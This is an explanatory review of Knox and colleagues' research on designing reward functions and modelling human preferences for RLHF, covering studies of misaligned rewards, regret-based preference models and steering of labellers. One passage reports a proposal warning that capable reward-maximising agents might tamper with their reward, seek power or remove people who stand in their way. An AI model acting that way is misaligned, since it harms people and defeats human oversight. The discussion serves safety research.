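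Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. They called the participants experts, though passing an in-depth course was enough to qualify, and most were doctoral students or advanced undergraduates. Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a function that failed to encode the task, because in at least one layout of the grid its best policy was not the best policy for avoiding hunger. Nearly all (97%) used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task from a simple reward for each step without hunger.

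Twenty-two participants had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues counted a submission as overfitted if one of the person's other attempts clearly beat it with at least one of three standard algorithms, and 15 of the 22 (68%) met that definition. One participant abandoned a function that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted another that scored 1,031. However, the test left out the participants' own algorithms and settings, so it would also count a submission that was worse with those too. The experiment with 5,196 functions is stronger evidence that overfitting happens.

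Most of the failures to encode the task had a simple cause. Participants decided how good each state was and wrote that down as its reward, but the agent adds rewards up. Participant 25 gave these scores:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |

The best policy under this reward function is to drink forever and never eat, even though its ranking of states looks sensible. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty, and once thirsty it loses a point for every step back to the water. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise avoids the problem, because drinking alone then earns nothing.

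Of the participants, 83% reasoned about rewards this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues noted that the untrained people in Knox and Stone's experiments had done much the same. The experts were writing rewards that would suit a TAMER agent, which considers only the present action, and giving them to agents that plan ahead.

### Measuring alignment

The check on preferences can reveal that a reward function is misaligned, but a designer choosing between two imperfect functions needs to know which is closer to what people want. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a measure for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Knox was one of the authors. It compares a person's ranking of trajectories, or of gambles over trajectories, with the ranking by expected return. If there are no ties, the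 coefficient is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

which is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a reversed ranking.

The function that gives 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash can also rank a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. The gamble has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so the function ranks it above staying parked, while a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. That seems too high for a function that would send out a car with a 10% chance of crashing. The coefficient depends on how many pairs are ranked differently, not on how serious the disagreements are.

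Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, guided by an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. The practitioners picked the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it, and they found the work less demanding when they had it. But the "expert" ranking came from the task's true score, so it contained none of the mistakes a person might make. The researchers also did not count the time needed to produce a ranking.

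In a follow-up without Knox, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task. They had to adjust eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent must land a spacecraft between two flags. This time a person had judged the trajectories. Agents trained with the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups had only six and five people. Tuning was still slow, as practitioners changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. The researchers therefore had a program learn the weights from people's preferences.

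The coefficient also needs enough data. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions for a racing game and used the coefficient to discard the worst before training. An AI model that could watch video supplied the preferences. The coefficient needed about 100 preferences before it was clearly better than guessing at predicting which trained agents this model would prefer. Their system collected at most 40 in a run, so the researchers concluded that the coefficient had probably not helped much. In Hungry Thirsty, by contrast, Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients based on 12 trajectories were close to those based on 1,200. But 12 fully ranked trajectories give 66 pairs, and Hungry Thirsty is much simpler than a racing game.

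### A process for designing reward functions

These tools help people judge or adjust an existing reward function. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) describes how someone without expertise might build one from scratch in three steps.

The designer begins by listing the aims of the task and asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time, and "avoid tolls" is a way to save money. The designer then needs a measurable quantity to represent each basic aim, such as the length of the trip in seconds for saving time.

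This usually produces more measurements than the reward function needs, so the designer next removes some. The designer draws a diagram of which measurements affect which others and gives each measurement a cost. A measurement can be left out if the function already accounts for everything that directly affects it. Shi and Knox showed that a standard network-flow algorithm can find the sufficient set with the lowest total cost.

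The last step sets the weights by asking a person to choose between invented trips, such as one that takes 20 minutes and costs $5 and one that takes 30 minutes and costs $2. Someone who chooses the faster trip is willing to pay $3 to save ten minutes, so they value each minute saved at more than 30 cents. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the algorithm chooses the next question to rule out as many of the remaining ones as it can.

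Shi and Knox presented theory and algorithms but no experiments. Nobody has yet shown that people without expertise can list their aims completely, draw a correct diagram of causes or answer the questions reliably. Mistaken answers could be a particular problem because the method never asks a question whose answer already follows from earlier ones. The answers therefore cannot contradict each other, and a mistake can rule out the right weights without anyone noticing. The second step can also replace an outcome with its causes, which fits poorly with the advice to reward outcomes.

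### Knox's views on reward design and AI risk

In his lecture, Knox gives designers one main rule, to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". If they also want to use shaping, he recommends keeping it in a separate function, so that they can see whether the agent is getting better at the task or only at collecting the extra rewards.

He also advises against discounting in the definition of any task that ends, because people do not value outcomes that way. Driving simulators often use steps of a tenth of a second. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 23 seconds ahead then counts for a tenth of its value and one 46 seconds ahead for a hundredth, so a crash a minute away hardly matters. The learning algorithm may still discount to make training more stable.

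Knox told a lecture audience, of designing an aligned reward function, "There are no best practices! (Well, not yet.)" He sketched some in the same lecture, and the sketch resembles the process he later developed with Shi.

Knox regards misaligned reward functions as a safety risk that will grow as AI systems become more capable and independent. In his Future of Life Institute statement, he cites the driving reward functions as an example and says that he moved from industry to academia to work on alignment. He also criticises computer scientists for adopting mathematically convenient assumptions about people without questioning them.

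Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong basis for advanced AI. In the lecture, Knox quotes a proposal to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan over the long term to maximise reward. According to the proposal, they might tamper with their reward, seek power or remove people who stand in their way, and no test of them could be both safe and valid. Knox does not dispute these dangers. He points out that the proposal also calls for rigorous technical and regulatory work before anyone permits such agents, and says his lecture covers work of this kind. He also thinks reinforcement learning is worth pursuing because a well-specified problem could lead to performance far beyond what people can demonstrate or recognise.

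This answers only part of the argument. Better reward design can give an agent the right objective, but the agent may still not learn to pursue it, and may still be dangerous to test. Knox accepts that there may be limits. His safety agenda is to find where reward design can cause dangerous misalignment, fix the problem where possible, and otherwise identify where people should not use reward design.

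Knox co-leads the AI+Human Objectives Initiative at the University of Texas with the linguist Kyle Mahowald and the philosopher Harvey Lederman. The initiative studies whether the social effects of advanced AI match human goals and values, especially how AI agents make decisions. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds it. Good Ventures lists a grant, probably the same one, of $885,000 over two years for AI safety research and field-building at the university, led by Knox and the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Knox told Wolman (2025), in *Good Systems Scholar Refines Alignment Research*, that the initiative should bring together academic researchers and the part of the AI safety movement influenced by effective altruism, because both would benefit from more contact.

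## What a choice between two behaviours reveals, 2022 to 2026

A designer who cannot write a good reward function can try to infer one from people's choices, as Christiano and colleagues did with pairs of video clips. This requires a preference model, which is an assumption about how a person's hidden goals lead them to choose one short piece of behaviour, called a segment, over another. Since 2022 Knox has studied which preference model describes people best and what happens when an algorithm relies on the wrong one.

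### Partial return and regret

The program starts with an arbitrary reward function and uses the preference model to calculate how probable each recorded choice would be if that function were right. It then adjusts the function to make the choices more probable, repeating this until the fit stops improving. The usual measure of fit is the loss, the average of −log P, where P is the model's probability for the option the person chose. Assigning each option a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and perfect prediction gives 0.

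Most such programs assume that people compare partial returns, the sums of the rewards within each segment:

P(A over B) = logistic(partial return of A − partial return of B)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns a difference x into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a large positive difference gives nearly 100%.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Their measure is regret. For a single step, regret is the return the agent could expect by acting perfectly from its current state, minus the return it could expect by taking the action it took and acting perfectly afterwards. This is 0 for a best action and positive for any other. The same quantity with its sign reversed is the optimal advantage. Adding up the regret of each step gives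 the regret of the segment, and people should tend to prefer the segment with less of it:

P(A over B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

Suppose a robot starts six moves from its charger and loses a point for every move until it gets there. In segment A it makes two moves towards the charger, and in segment B it makes two moves away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose A only half the time.

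The best possible return from the starting point is −6. After segment A, the robot is four moves away and can still finish with −6, so the regret is 0. After segment B, it is eight moves away and the best it can finish with is −2 − 8 = −10, so the regret is 4. The regret model therefore gives A a probability of logistic(4), or about 98%, of being chosen.

Partial return can even be higher for the worse segment. Knox and colleagues compared a car speeding towards a brick wall, but yet to hit it, with a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The speeding car has lost no reward so far, while the scraped car has lost some, so the partial return model predicts a preference for the car that is about to crash.

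Recommender systems are Knox's example of designers reusing a psychological model without checking it. A system that learns from clicks has to assume something about how clicks relate to what users want. Partial return had spread similarly, from research on simulated robots to the training of language models.

### What choices can identify

Researchers can compare preference models by asking how much people's choices would reveal if people followed each model exactly. They call a model identifiable if, given unlimited choices of this kind, every reward function that fits those choices perfectly has the same best policies as the person's own reward function.

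Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable. Only segments made up entirely of best actions have a regret of 0, so they rank highest, and together they show which actions are best in every state. The partial return model is not identifiable in three situations.

The partial return model can fail when people choose without error. Suppose a gamble pays r or loses 10 with equal probability, while a safe option pays 0. A person judging by partial return prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether r is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if r is more than 10, so the agent cannot learn from these choices whether to take it. A person judging by regret would prefer the gamble when r is 11, even after seeing it lose, and the safe option when r is 9. Some inconsistency helps the partial return model, because how often people prefer one outcome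 to another indicates how much better they think it is.

It also fails in tasks whose length depends on what the agent does. Adding 2 to every reward raises the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. But the robot would now earn +1 for each move, so it would do best by never reaching the charger.

The last failure occurs when each segment is a single step. The discount factor then has no effect on a segment's partial return, so choices between segments cannot be used to infer how much later rewards should count. This is usually the case for language models, because each segment is one response.

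### The delivery experiment

The proof doesn't show whether people actually judge by regret. To find out, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. The van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. It also loses 1 or 2 with each move, depending on the road surface, gains 1 for a coin and loses 1 for a roadblock. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

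The regret model predicted these choices better, with a loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for the partial return model. Neither model was very accurate. These losses mean that the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the option the person chose, and the partial return model about 54%.

Knox and colleagues then divided the choices into training sets of different sizes, learned a reward function from each and calculated its best policy. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one. The researchers had collected a second batch of choices solely to improve the partial return model's results, and without that batch its policies did worse than moving at random.

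### Goals and beliefs

Regret is harder to compute than partial return because it depends on the best policy for each reward function being considered, and that function changes at every round of fitting. Knox and colleagues approximated regret using a set of policies prepared in advance. This was still slower than using partial return, and their reward function had only six features, so the experiment does not show that the approach would work on a large task.

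The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when they know little about the task. When outcomes depend partly on chance, it assumes that people will prefer a sound decision that turned out badly to a poor one that turned out well, such as buying a winning lottery ticket.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, objected that choices reflect what people believe as well as what they want. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the left side of the grid will reappear on the right, near the treasure. The person therefore prefers to see the robot go left. A program that uses the real layout, and is built on the assumption that the person knows it, will infer that the person values going left for its own sake.

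Marklund and Van Roy proposed scoring a segment by its bootstrapped return:

partial return + V(final state)

Here V is the person's estimate, right or wrong, of the rewards still to come. The program learns the reward function and V together, so the mistake about the edge of the grid ends up in V, not in the reward function. Choices between segments that end in the same state are especially useful because V cancels out.

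They tested this on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed the robot could pass through walls. The program recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, over eight times as many as Knox and colleagues had collected from real people.

The simulated people also followed the bootstrapped model exactly. Marklund and Van Roy found that none of the three models reliably recovers the goals of people who have false beliefs and judge by regret instead. Their objection to regret is therefore stronger than their evidence for the bootstrapped model, which would need to be tested on human choices.

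### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, most RLHF systems have relied on the wrong preference model, yet they work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023).

The fitting program looks for a score for each step so that the totals explain people's choices. If people judge by regret, the scores that fit best are optimal advantages, but designers who assume partial return treat them as rewards. For the robot, a move towards the charger scores 0 and a move away scores −2, whereas the true reward is −1 for both.

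Using exact advantages as rewards does no harm, because the same policies remain best at any discount factor. A best action always scores 0 and any other action scores less, so the agent can get the highest possible return, 0, only by choosing best actions throughout. The safe shaping method of Ng and colleagues produces the same scores when Φ(s) is the best return available from state s. The agent learns faster because it can tell which action is best from the immediate score alone, much as a TAMER agent does.

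However, errors in the learned scores can cause trouble. Here too, people's choices do not determine where zero should be. If the learned scores are all 1.5 too high, the robot gets 1.5 for a move towards the charger and −0.5 for a move away. It then gains 1 from every trip back and forth and never finishes, which is the positive circuits problem again. If the scores are too low, an agent may hurry to end a task it should continue.

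Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the scores as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. Adding a constant to every score does not affect the second kind of agent. The two kinds performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small simulated grids. In 73 of those 75, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the agent could gain by looping and whether the best policy ended the task.

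Designers can reduce the problem by extending the training data with steps that come after the task ends and are worth 0. This moves the scores of the best actions towards 0, but not all the way.

The same argument gives a different reason why language model training can ignore the scores of later responses. If the scores are rewards, ignoring later ones amounts to a discount factor of 0, which is hard to justify for a long conversation. If they are optimal advantages, the person comparing the responses has already considered where each would lead, so choosing the highest-scoring response is correct.

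The code is the same in both cases, and Knox and colleagues did not test their interpretation on a language model. The interpretation depends on people being able to foresee how a conversation will develop, and Marklund and Van Roy's objection also applies here.

### Training a policy without a reward function

If people's choices reveal which actions are best, a program may not need to learn a reward function. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov, Knox and colleagues (2023) showed how to learn a policy directly from those choices.

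They began with a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for varying its actions, with a number α setting how much this counts. In this setting, the best policy π* takes action a in state s with probability e^(A*(s,a)/α), where A* is the optimal advantage. Taking logarithms gives

A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

The next step is to put this expression into the regret model in place of the advantages. Leaving out discounting, the result is

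P(A over B) = logistic(α × sum of log π in A − α × sum of log π in B)

Only the policy π is now unknown, and the program adjusts it to make people's choices as probable as possible. Suppose α is 1 and the policy gives a probability of 0.8 to each of the robot's two moves in segment A and 0.1 to each of its two moves in segment B. The products are 0.64 and 0.01, so the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.01), or about 98%. The probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1, so the program cannot shift them all by a constant, which removes the uncertainty about where zero lies.

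Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks and compared it with one that learns a reward function and then applies reinforcement learning. With few comparisons per segment, their method did better on five of the six tasks when the program received measurements of the robot and nearby objects, and about equally well on most tasks when it received images. It also trained 1.6 times as fast and had 2.1 million adjustable parameters, compared with 9.6 million for the other method.

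These tests favoured the new method, because a program had generated the choices using the regret model. Four other datasets contained 100 or 500 real human choices about simulated walking and hopping. Contrastive Preference Learning was clearly best on one, about level with the leading method on another, and behind on two. Its worst score was 48 against 77. Hejna and colleagues suggested that the person who labelled that dataset was following preset rules rather than judging by regret.

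Developers already train language models with a similar method, Direct Preference Optimization, which also uses no separate reward model. Hejna and colleagues showed that Direct Preference Optimization is a special case of their own method, the case where each segment is a single response to the same prompt.

### Steering people towards a model

Designers can also try to change how people answer, so that their choices fit the model an algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game. One showed people each segment's partial return or regret, another trained them to calculate one of these and choose by it, and the third changed only the wording of the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to choose by partial return,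 the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage them to choose by regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making".

The table shows how often people's choices agreed with each model:

| Method | Target model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
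| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. In each experiment, people who had not been steered agreed with regret more often than with partial return, which supports the 2022 finding with new participants.

Displaying the numbers requires already knowing the reward function, so doing so shows only that steering is possible. Training and rewording are practical, but the evidence for them is weaker. These experiments had nine or ten people per group, and the significance tests counted choices rather than people, although each person made about 50 choices. In the wording experiment, the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants, mostly for failing checks of understanding or attention.

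In a follow-up, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the delivery game and then had them judge segments from a different game, set in space. Training in partial return raised agreement with the intended model from 60.0% to 86.3%, but training in regret made almost no difference, with agreement at 72.9% without it and 72.6% with it. People who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate, and the researchers suspected fatigue. In another follow-up, which added tunnels that sent the van to random places, changing the question did not significantly increase agreement.

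Steering mostly led to better reward functions, with one exception. People trained to use partial return in the delivery game followed it closely, yet the program learned worse reward functions from their choices than from those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attributed this to partial return's identifiability problems, which mean that people's goals can't always be inferred from their choices, even when they follow the model closely.

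Steering also raises a worry about manipulation. The researchers say they aim to change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. In the experiments they taught everyone the same reward function, so they could compare what the program learned with it. In ordinary use nobody knows the correct reward function, so it would be hard to tell whether training had made people's judgements clearer or replaced them with the trainer's. A company could, perhaps without meaning to, word its questions in a way that produced the answers it wanted.

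An unchanged interface still has this influence, because every question has some wording. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite Treiman and colleagues, who found that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe they are training an AI. They also cite a 2026 paper by D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth that treats RLHF as a form of survey design.

Asking people whether they accept the rule they have learned is a partial safeguard. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained to use regret in the delivery game rated their rule 6.3 on average, while those trained to use partial return rated theirs 4.2. The second group still followed their rule in about three quarters of their choices, so an algorithm trained on those choices would have learned from judgements they did not fully share.
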